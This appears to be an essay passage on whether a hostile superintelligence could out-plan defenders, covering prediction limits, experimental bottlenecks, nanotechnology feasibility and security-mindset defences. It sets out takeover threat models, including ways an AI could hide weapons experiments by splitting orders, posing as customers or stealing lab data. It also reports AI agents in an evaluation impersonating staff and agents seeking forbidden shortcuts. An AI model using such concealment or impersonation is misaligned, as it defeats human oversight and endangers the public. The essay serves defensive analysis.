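Chaos can even let a controller steer a system with less force, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used the little fuel left in a satellite called ISEE-3 to send it to a comet after several close passes of the Moon. The controllers could do this because they knew the satellite's position accurately and could correct its course along the way.

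Agents can also choose plans that avoid the unpredictable parts of a system. Professional pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper and repeatedly aim it at the same ramp. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that, in general, the only way to learn what many systems will do is to work through every step. But he adds that such systems always contain pockets where a shortcut exists, and that science mostly studies those. An adversary could look for plans that stay within these pockets.

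Some plans, such as acquiring money and computers, work in nearly every future. Somebody who releases a contagious disease doesn't have to know who will infect whom. An adversary can also make many attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, 100 of them have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success. This works only if the failures don't alert anybody.

An adversary only needs to predict better than its opponent. In June 1944, Allied forecasters spotted a short break in the storms over the English Channel. The Germans expected the bad weather to continue, and Field Marshal Rommel went home for his wife's birthday. Seeing a day or two further ahead was enough for the Allies to surprise the Germans on D-Day. The Allies' advantage came largely from having more weather reports from the Atlantic, which fits titotal's argument about data better than an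 explanation based on superior intellect.

Competition can also use up a forecasting advantage. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The founder said the AI couldn't do it again because it had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

### Which plans survive

These limits rule out long chains of events in which every step must go exactly right and the planner can't adjust along the way. For example, nobody could make a remark today that was sure to start a particular war on a particular day ten years from now. The limits also rule out plans that depend on a fact the adversary has no data about, at least until it steals the answer or runs an experiment to find it.

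In most of the attacks that worry defenders, the attacker can adjust along the way. A hacker learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked and can try something else. Cortés didn't foresee that the Aztecs would drive him out of Tenochtitlan, but he found allies and came back. A defender can therefore rule out a master plan that unfolds exactly as intended for a decade, but not an attacker who keeps checking the situation and adapting.

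Defenders can sometimes tighten these limits on an adversary's planning. If a guard chooses patrol times by rolling dice, no opponent can work them out without seeing the dice or the guard. Denying an adversary feedback may help even more. The program that beat KataGo would have been much less likely to succeed if it had been allowed only one game.

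## Physical experiments as a source of delay and of warning

An adversary that lacks a fact can try to learn it by experiment. But experiments take time, however fast the adversary thinks, and they need materials, equipment and often people, so someone may notice them.

Kevin Kelly argues in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that intelligence can't eliminate the time experiments take. He quotes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, and a few hours later works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and within two days it has the parts of a microscopic machine that can build better machines. Kelly says this scenario rests on "thinkism", the belief that thinking well enough can solve any problem. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every published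 paper, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to collect it from living cells, and a more intelligent biologist can't make the cells grow faster.

The protein-folding part of the scenario has largely come true. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, often within minutes. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over half a century. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, notes that a single experiment of this kind can take months and cost thousands of dollars.

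### Five things that limit intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tried to work out how far these delays would hold back a very capable AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- complexity and chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
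- the laws of physics

He thinks intelligence can find ways around most of these over time, though not around the laws of physics. For example, an AI might invent a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals.

Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that most of this progress comes from about one major discovery a year, and that cleverer people could have made many of these discoveries sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could do 100 years of biology in one year, because some experiments can't start until others have finished, even though laboratories can run many side by side.

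Amodei's estimate assumes an AI that obeys the law. A hostile one could ignore the rules on human trials, and it might also need less testing. Amodei points out that trials of new medicines are slow largely because most new medicines barely work, so measuring their benefit takes a huge study. Large effects show up much sooner. An attacker wants large effects and doesn't have to prove that anything is safe, so the years it takes to approve a drug are a poor guide to how long an attack would take to develop.

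### How much faster thinking helps

Suppose a project takes ten years, three of them spent on physical trials and seven on thinking. If an AI thinks 1,000 times faster than people, the seven years shrink to about two and a half days, but the trials still take three years. In general, if trials make up a fraction f of the project and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

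1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

With f = 0.3 and s = 1,000, this is about 3.3. Thinking a million times faster would barely improve on that, because the trials already take up nearly all the remaining time.

But a better thinker might also choose its trials better. If it needed only a tenth as many, the trials would take about three and a half months, and the whole project would finish about 33 times faster.

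| Share of the original project spent on trials | Speed-up with the same trials | Speed-up with a tenth of the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | about 500 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 92 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 33 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 |

AI research provides a rough check on the formula. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in the year to October 2026, while staff informally reported being twelve times as productive. A speed-up of 2 with s = 12 gives an f of about 0.45. On those figures, faster researchers can't speed up nearly half of the original work, such as waiting for experiments to run, even though the experiments are computer programs. The estimate is rough because the productivity figure is informal and the public report left out most of the evidence METR found most useful.

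Delays like these don't have to stop progress from accelerating. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether shortages of training data could stop AI progress from compounding, and concludes that they would only slow it.

### How many trials good judgment saves

Kelly and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about how many experiments a better thinker could do without. There must be some minimum. Suppose that one of 1,000 possible explanations is right and each experiment has two possible results. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A thinker who can always design an experiment that rules out half of the remaining explanations needs only 10, but nobody can reliably do it in fewer. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the blog Noahpinion, thinks intelligence in general has a similar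 limit. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes hardly any difference. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't show how close human intelligence is to that point.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the saving directly in AI research. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

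A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an AI could cut the trials in the ten-year project by the same factor, the speed-up would rise from 3.3 to about 7.6. The leading models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model released about six months after Opus 5.5 would reach the tenfold saving.

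The trend may not carry over to other kinds of research. The tasks gave quick, clear results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the scores of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The models also mostly combined or adjusted published methods. None of the 540 submissions examined contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either.

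The models also had a weakness that would be a bigger problem in a real laboratory. The best human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier scores from the same runs, and asked them to predict the next score. The simplest method, repeating the last score, gives a baseline error, and random variation makes some error unavoidable. The best models had closed about half the gap between these two error levels. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

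Thinking harder between experiments seems to help a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model think for longer, it became 1.38 times as efficient, but the cost rose by 53%. The margin of error for the efficiency gain included no improvement.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on. Anthropic has built a partial test of this ability from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only an estimated 77% of the time, so even they often disagree about which proposal is better.

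### Experiments in invented worlds

A model can do well on a scientific problem because it remembers the answer. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) prevents this by testing AI systems in five simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours. Each world had about five hidden rules and three to six instruments, and an AI system had up to 24 hours to discover the rules by experiment.

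GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the invented chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world based on cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in physics, ecology or genetics. These scores are generous, because they are each model's best of three attempts and Rowstron and Chadha didn't deduct anything for false rules. Still, the models discovered laws that they couldn't have read about.

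Another of their tests measured how many experiments the models used to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients, with a penalty for every experiment after the first 15. When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. GPT-5.4 ran about 22.5 when it could also carry over general advice from earlier attempts. But Gemini 3.1 found better materials on average, so GPT-5.4 may have run fewer experiments partly because it stopped at worse materials.

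There is less evidence from real laboratories. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system that proposed a drug for an eye disease, but people had chosen the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other scientists had independently made 736 of them by the time DeepMind published the list. Nobody had tried to make most of the predicted structures, so these figures show how far prediction can get ahead of testing rather than a success rate.

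Adding more AI scientists may not help as much as one would expect, either. When Bisht and colleagues asked for ten new hypotheses based on a materials science paper, a single model produced the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten different models contributing one hypothesis each produced the equivalent of 3.6.

### Where trials matter most

The wait for a result varies widely between fields. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, contrasts compiling a program, which can return detailed error messages in milliseconds, with hiring somebody to order a protein from a laboratory. Bisht and colleagues contrast checking a mathematical proof, which takes seconds, with making a new material, which can take months.

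| Field | Typical wait for one result | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Seconds, if a computer can check the proof | Almost nobody |
| Software | Milliseconds to days | Whoever owns the computers |
| Biology | Days or weeks for cells, months for animals, often years for people | Suppliers, laboratory staff, neighbours |
| Manufacturing | Weeks or months for a prototype | Suppliers, factory staff, power companies |

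An AI would therefore make the fastest progress in the fields where outsiders see the least. The attack on the HAWK signature method took a model about 60 hours and needed only computers. If a hostile AI had found it, there would have been no suspicious delivery to investigate. Defenders should expect less warning of a broken cipher than of a new disease or a new kind of machine.

Very large-scale computing is easier to notice because it requires buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of studies by an AI research group, includes a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. An AI that needed a site like that for its experiments would have trouble keeping it secret.

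### What a secret programme leaves behind

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a small weapons programme can look like from outside. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, but neighbours complained about the smell. In June 1994 the cult killed several people with the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where police at first suspected a local man whose wife was badly injured. The next month, people living near the cult's compound complained of fumes. Police took soil samples, and in November a laboratory found chemicals left behind by sarin. In March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

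The cult had bought its chemicals through front companies and recruited science graduates to work with them. A hostile AI that needed physical trials would probably leave similar traces. It would have to order materials, power its equipment, dispose of failed prototypes and find people to do whatever its machines couldn't. Suppliers, electricity companies, hospitals and the recruits themselves might notice something odd, but each would see only a small part of the evidence, as American officials did before Pearl Harbor.

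Something missing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

### How to hide an experiment

The cult was careless, and a more capable organisation could hide its trials inside ordinary research. From the 1970s the Soviet Union developed biological weapons within Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments didn't learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but even this didn't expose the programme, because the government blamed contaminated meat and some Western scientists believed it.

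An AI could also divide its work among suppliers. In the scenario Kelly quotes, each of the dozen laboratories receives a single order and has no reason to know about the other eleven. The AI might also pose as a legitimate customer. In October 2026, AI agents undergoing a safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. Epoch AI found out, but a busy supplier might miss a similar deception.

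Some trials could be run in simulation, without ordering any materials. The Technium essay argues that somebody still has to check the simulation against the real process, which takes as long as that process does, and Duraisamy adds that simulations introduce their own errors. Simulation does work for nuclear weapons. The United States hasn't conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992 and relies partly on simulations to maintain its stockpile, but it can compare them with the results of more than 1,000 earlier tests.

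Sometimes designers understand the physics well enough to skip the final test. The designers of the Hiroshima bomb never exploded one beforehand because they were confident that such a simple design would work. They were less sure of the plutonium bomb, so they tested one in the New Mexico desert first. An adversary with better theories could skip more tests, and defenders would lose the delay and warning those tests provide.

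Existing data can replace trials as well. In ARIA's early runs, some AI agents looked for records of previous attempts, which would have saved a lot of work, instead of experimenting, until Rowstron and Chadha blocked their access. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a program trained on chemists' unpublished failures chose better conditions for new reactions than experienced chemists did. Published papers are less useful because they usually leave out failures and many of the practical tricks that make an experiment work. But an AI that broke into a company's servers could get years of experimental results without ordering any lab supplies.

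### Making experiments easier to notice

The number of trials affects the chance of a warning as well as the delay. Suppose each trial has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of making somebody suspicious enough to investigate. A project with 200 trials then has an 87% chance of attracting attention at least once. If better judgment cuts the trials to 20, that chance falls to 18%. But if defenders can raise the chance per trial to 5%, the chance for the 20-trial project rises to 64%.

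Companies that make custom DNA and proteins could compare their records, so that somebody can see a dozen harmless-looking orders together. Automated laboratories that accept work over the internet could check who their customers are and require a named person to take responsibility for each experiment.

Bisht and colleagues propose requiring AI scientists to register each hypothesis in a central database before running a simulation or an automated laboratory test. They want to stop AI systems from running huge numbers of tests and reporting only the successes. The same database could help with security if laboratories refused unregistered work, although an adversary could register a false purpose.

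Bisht and colleagues also want the database to record failed experiments so that future AI systems can learn from them. If the database were fully public, an adversary could learn from these failures too, and would need fewer trials of its own. It would be safer to let inspectors see everything and withhold the most dangerous results from everyone else.

Somebody also has to act on a warning in time. The Japanese police eventually planned to search Aum Shinrikyo's compounds on 22 March 1995, but the subway attack came on 20 March.

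## Molecular nanotechnology as a test of the argument

When people ask how a superintelligence could defeat humanity, a common answer is molecular nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule with tiny machines. Yudkowsky used this example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In his scenario, an AI orders custom-made proteins that form a first small factory, which builds self-copying machines out of a much harder, diamond-like material.

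He calls the scenario a "lower bound" because he claims only that a superintelligence could do at least this well, and it would use a better plan if it found one. He chose nanotechnology because people have analysed in some detail what should be physically possible, and he thinks even the minimum would be enough for the AI to win. People can check this strategy using existing designs, criticism and experimental results, which they can't do for most of the strategies that worry him, because those have no name.

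### Chemistry with a robot arm

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas, where they collide at random until the right ones react. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot, so that the bond forms there. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined "assemblers" that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and warned that they could threaten life on Earth. In the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis, he tried to show that physics allows such machines.

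*Nanosystems* describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices join molecules into parts, and conveyors carry the parts to larger devices that join them into larger parts. This continues until the product is big enough to pick up. The product can be another factory. The main raw material could be as simple as natural gas, according to *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who tried to develop the idea.

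Such a factory would be fast because its machines are small. An arm a million times shorter than a factory robot's has a millionth as far to move, so at the same speed it completes a million times as many operations per second. Drexler expected each device to carry out about a million reactions per second, with errors as rare as those of a computer's switches.

The machines would also have to cope with heat, which makes everything at this scale shake. If a tip has stiffness s, at absolute temperature T it typically strays sideways by

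√(k_B · T / s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A tip a hundred times softer strays ten times as far, which is more than the length of the bond. This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials such as diamond.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

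The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Several atoms move during a reaction, and Smalley thought an assembler would need a finger to control each one. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, there wouldn't be room for enough of them (the "fat fingers" problem). A finger might also bond to the atom it was carrying and be unable to let go (the "sticky fingers" problem).

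Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003. In July he wrote in *Toward closure* (2003) that Smalley had apparently retracted the claim of impossibility, but this conclusion was premature. The rest of their exchange appears in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Drexler's main reply was that none of his designs had fingers. The designs would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, don't need a finger for each atom either.

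Addressing the comparison with enzymes, Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them couldn't make steel, silicon or anything else that biology can't make. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Their machines would bring molecules together at the right angle and keep other molecules away. If the reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the tool, the position or the target. Smalley replied that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to form "a very, very short list".

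Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. Smalley's claim about water was also weak. Chemists make many things without water, including diamond grown from hot gas, and they had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist he knew of would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

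But Smalley was right to ask which reactions would work. Drexler pointed to the calculations in *Nanosystems* but didn't name any reaction of the required kind that anyone had carried out. The New Atlantis (2004) observed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. That was some reason to take them seriously, but a design that has survived ten years of criticism can still fail when someone tries to build it.

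### The experts and the drawing

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. In response, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a National Academies review, found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices but had no way of correcting mistakes.

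Mistakes add up quickly. If each step succeeds with probability p, a structure that takes n steps comes out right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, a 1,000-step structure has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-step structure has a chance of less than 1 in 20,000.

The committee also considered factories like Drexler's and found that the arguments for them used accepted science, but that few of the key ideas had any experimental support. It concluded that the factories' eventual speed, error rate and range of reactions "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets, which came 54 years before a rocket put a satellite into orbit, and to recent studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

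The committee was in much the same position as the 11th-century householder looking at the drawing of an air conditioner. Its members had a book describing the machine but couldn't say whether it would work. The comparison isn't exact, because *Nanosystems* is an outline rather than a complete design, and the committee knew the relevant laws of physics, whereas the householder didn't. But it suggests that a strategy can be strongly uncontainable without using any new physics, because the defender may lack ordinary facts, such as which of a thousand possible reactions work in practice.

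### Ten months with a diamond

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. In 1989 IBM researchers used one to push 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. Xenon barely sticks to anything, so this was much easier than making or breaking strong bonds. In 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms on a silicon surface using mechanical force alone.

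titotal reviewed the attempts to do something similar with diamond in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while supporters of nanofactories use it for almost any very stiff material. The main project was the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its work was theoretical.

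One of its papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal compares the task to laying bricks when you have to glue your hand to each brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then rip your hand away. The better of two versions of the tool failed to leave the carbon behind in four out of five attempts, although it succeeded every time in a later, more detailed simulation. Two tools that touched could also fuse together. The sticking problem Smalley described was therefore real even for designs that didn't use fingers.

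Philip Moriarty, who had been one of the project's critics, led its only experimental team at the University of Nottingham. In 2008 his team began working with diamond, and after ten months it had only a few blurry pictures of the surface. When the microscope's tip loses its shape on silicon, you can often repair it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. A theorist could easily have missed this problem. The team then changed to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch on its surface.

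titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Supporters' forecasts had been much too optimistic. Drexler's estimate in 1995 was 2015, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that he expected the technology by 2010 at the latest.

### Carbon on silicon

The next advances came within three years from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that works on silicon. Its researchers include Freitas and Merkle.

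The arrangement of atoms at the tip of an ordinary microscope needle is hard to determine and can change whenever the needle touches something. The company solved this by scattering tall, identical molecules over a surface and moving a flat-topped silicon probe above them, so that each molecule acts as a needle and produces an image of the probe. Each molecule stands on three legs and has a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped with iodine. Removing the iodine makes the carbon reactive, and the researchers can then press the probe against it. They use a fresh molecule to inspect the result.

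Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, removed two hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-covered silicon and placed a pair of carbon atoms in the gap. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon.

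| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair in a prepared gap | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

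Done in order, the four operations on carbon in prepared gaps produce two chains side by side. Multiplying the operations' success rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. The largest carbon pattern Cowie and colleagues made was an X of 18 atoms.

The results on bare silicon bear directly on the Drexler–Smalley dispute because they show the sticky fingers problem. The carbon was supposed to come off the tool and stay on the silicon as the probe and the tool separated, but it often stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom out with it. Blue and colleagues controlled this effect by replacing a germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortening the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time. In Cowie and colleagues' experiments, covering the surface with hydrogen and preparing a gap made placing carbon much more reliable.

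*Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary on the experiments, concludes that in these limited systems, fat and sticky fingers were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". It comes from a group interested in cryonics, which has a reason to be optimistic because it hopes nanotechnology will one day revive frozen patients. Still, the conclusion seems right, since Smalley's list of reliable reactions now has a few entries.

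A factory is much further off. The company works in an extreme vacuum at −196°C or below. It hopes to sell the technology and keeps its data private. A run of 163 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. Without correction, a part made in a million steps would need a failure rate below one in a million per step to have a good chance of coming out right. Blue and colleagues took a first step toward correcting errors when they found an unwanted silicon atom and removed it.

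Speed may be a bigger obstacle. A bacterium contains about 100 billion atoms, so a machine that placed one atom per second would take about 3,000 years to place that many. At Drexler's million operations a second, it would take about 28 hours. The current method also uses up a tool molecule in each reaction, and nobody has shown how to reload one.

AI could speed up parts of the work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. titotal had expected AI to help with this kind of task, but people to remain a bottleneck, for example when preparing samples. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

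### What bacteria already prove

Molecular machines can copy themselves, as bacteria do all the time. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* points out that one bacterium can become more than a million in 20 generations.

Cells also place molecules accurately. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, adds more than ten building blocks a second and makes a mistake roughly once in several thousand. When a cell copies its DNA, it checks the copy and repairs most of the errors, leaving about one per billion DNA letters. The National Research Council found that simple self-assembly lacks this kind of correction.

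With engineered biology, the question is how far people or an AI could improve on existing cells. Progress here has been much faster than with diamond. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold. titotal considers machines made from DNA the most promising area of nanotechnology and mentions one that targeted tumours in mice.

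Bacteria prove much less about diamond-like machines, because bacteria are soft and full of water, and no living thing builds with anything like Drexler's conveyors and stiff arms. Someone who argues that nanofactories must be possible because bacteria exist is using evidence for one technology to support a different one.

*AGI Ruin* connects the two by having proteins build the first factory, and Drexler proposed a similar route in 2003. This step is probably the weakest part of the scenario. titotal asks why a floppy biological arm would place atoms better than a steady, computer-controlled tip, when placing them is difficult even with the tip. The formula for shaking supports this objection, because a soft arm at room temperature moves much further than a stiff one near absolute zero. Proteins could still be useful if they built larger and stiffer blocks first, so the arms didn't have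 to place single atoms.

### How much a doubtful example matters

In the comments on titotal's review, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that a self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material is possible at all, while titotal gave between 0 and 10%. When they allowed any material, both gave about a 95% chance that something more impressive than existing microbes is possible, although Kokotajlo had a more powerful machine in mind.

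They also disagreed about how long it would take. Kokotajlo guessed that a million superintelligences with a cooperative country at their disposal would have about a 50% chance of building some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years. titotal expected experiments to slow them down, because human laboratory workers are slow and an automated laboratory would take people years to build. Both admitted that they were guessing.

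One can therefore reject diamond machines and still worry about superintelligence. titotal agrees, and writes in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the LessWrong discussion of the review, that the review was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology because it was well analysed, not because it was the easiest way to win. Kokotajlo expects that if developing nanotechnology took an AI ten years, the AI would find a better way.

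But if nanotechnology counts as evidence for the general argument when it looks feasible, it has to count against it when it doesn't. Let W be the claim that a superintelligence would have a way to win, and N the claim that nanotechnology would be within its reach. Then

P(W) = P(W|N) × P(N) + P(W|not N) × P(not N)

If ruling out N leaves your probability for W unchanged, then confirming N must leave it unchanged too. Suppose you give W a 60% probability and N a 30% probability, and you are sure that N would be enough to win. Learning that N is false should then lower your probability for W to about 43%, which is a real reduction but far from enough to settle whether W is true.

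Someone who answers every failed example with "then it would use something else" may be right, but the failed examples don't support that answer. Support has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of people repeatedly missing good strategies in a similar domain. Biology has such a record. Failures should also count for more as they accumulate. If critics examined twenty promising routes and all of them failed, that would be decent evidence that winning routes are rare.

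*AGI Ruin* points out that nobody could feasibly train an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to build it would therefore have to generalise from other tasks, and that this makes it harder to keep safe. But it also means that an AI couldn't master nanotechnology the way AlphaZero mastered Go. It would have to get the chemistry nearly right from theory and a limited number of trials, and the theorists who tried this with diamond didn't foresee the trouble with the microscope's tip.

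## Building defences that do not depend on a list of attacks

Defenders who prepared only for diamond-like nanomachines would probably have prepared for the wrong attack. They can do better by protecting whatever an attack would have to reach, which doesn't require knowing which attack is coming. Good computer security already works this way, and the thinking behind it is called the security mindset.

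### Ants by post

In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card to fill in with your address so that the company could post you some. His friend was surprised that you could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone you named. He also mentions a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and who wondered who else could have collected it.

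Schneier argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security experts think about how to make them fail. One reader objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another answered that engineers mostly plan for accidents, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, rather than for somebody trying to bring the building down.

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue, shows how much this matters. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second could not be expected to find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

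Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills, a division he says is his own. The easier skill, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block each one. Schneier's examples mostly show this skill. The harder skill is to ask what you are assuming when you call a system safe, and to redesign the system so you have to assume less. The harder skill matters more against an uncontainable adversary because it doesn't depend on imagining the attack.

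### The password file

The dialogue's main example is a computer that keeps passwords in a file so it can check them. An ordinary paranoid programmer imagines an attacker reading the file and moves it to a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it in case the attacker gets in there too. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key must also be on the machine, and the programmer hides the key. The same reasoning would lead the programmer to encrypt that key, hide the second key somewhere else, and continue until there are seven keys.

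Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of seven keys. If these chances were independent, the attacker would find all seven only once in 10 million attempts. But suppose there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk. That flaw would reveal every key, so the risk of the attacker finding all seven is about 1%, and adding an eighth key would hardly reduce it. The code that hides the eighth key might even contain such a flaw.

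The better solution is to store only a *hash* of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When you log in, the computer hashes what you typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file can't log in by typing a hash, because the computer would hash it again. The programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk, so the defence also covers ways of reading it that nobody has thought of.

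Password hashing still depends on other assumptions. The hash function could have an undiscovered weakness, as some ciphers did, so the programmer should keep protecting the password file as a second line of defence. Users also choose bad passwords, so programmers add a *salt*, a random string that they combine with each password before hashing, so that a thief can't use one ready-made table of hashes against every user.

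Yudkowsky suggests writing down all such assumptions without words like "secure" or "too hard". "Nobody can guess the password" then becomes two checkable statements. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which roughly means that a guesser faces 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) equally likely possibilities. The second is that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. This follows if the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these limits allow about 780 billion tries, which gives the attacker less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing a given password.

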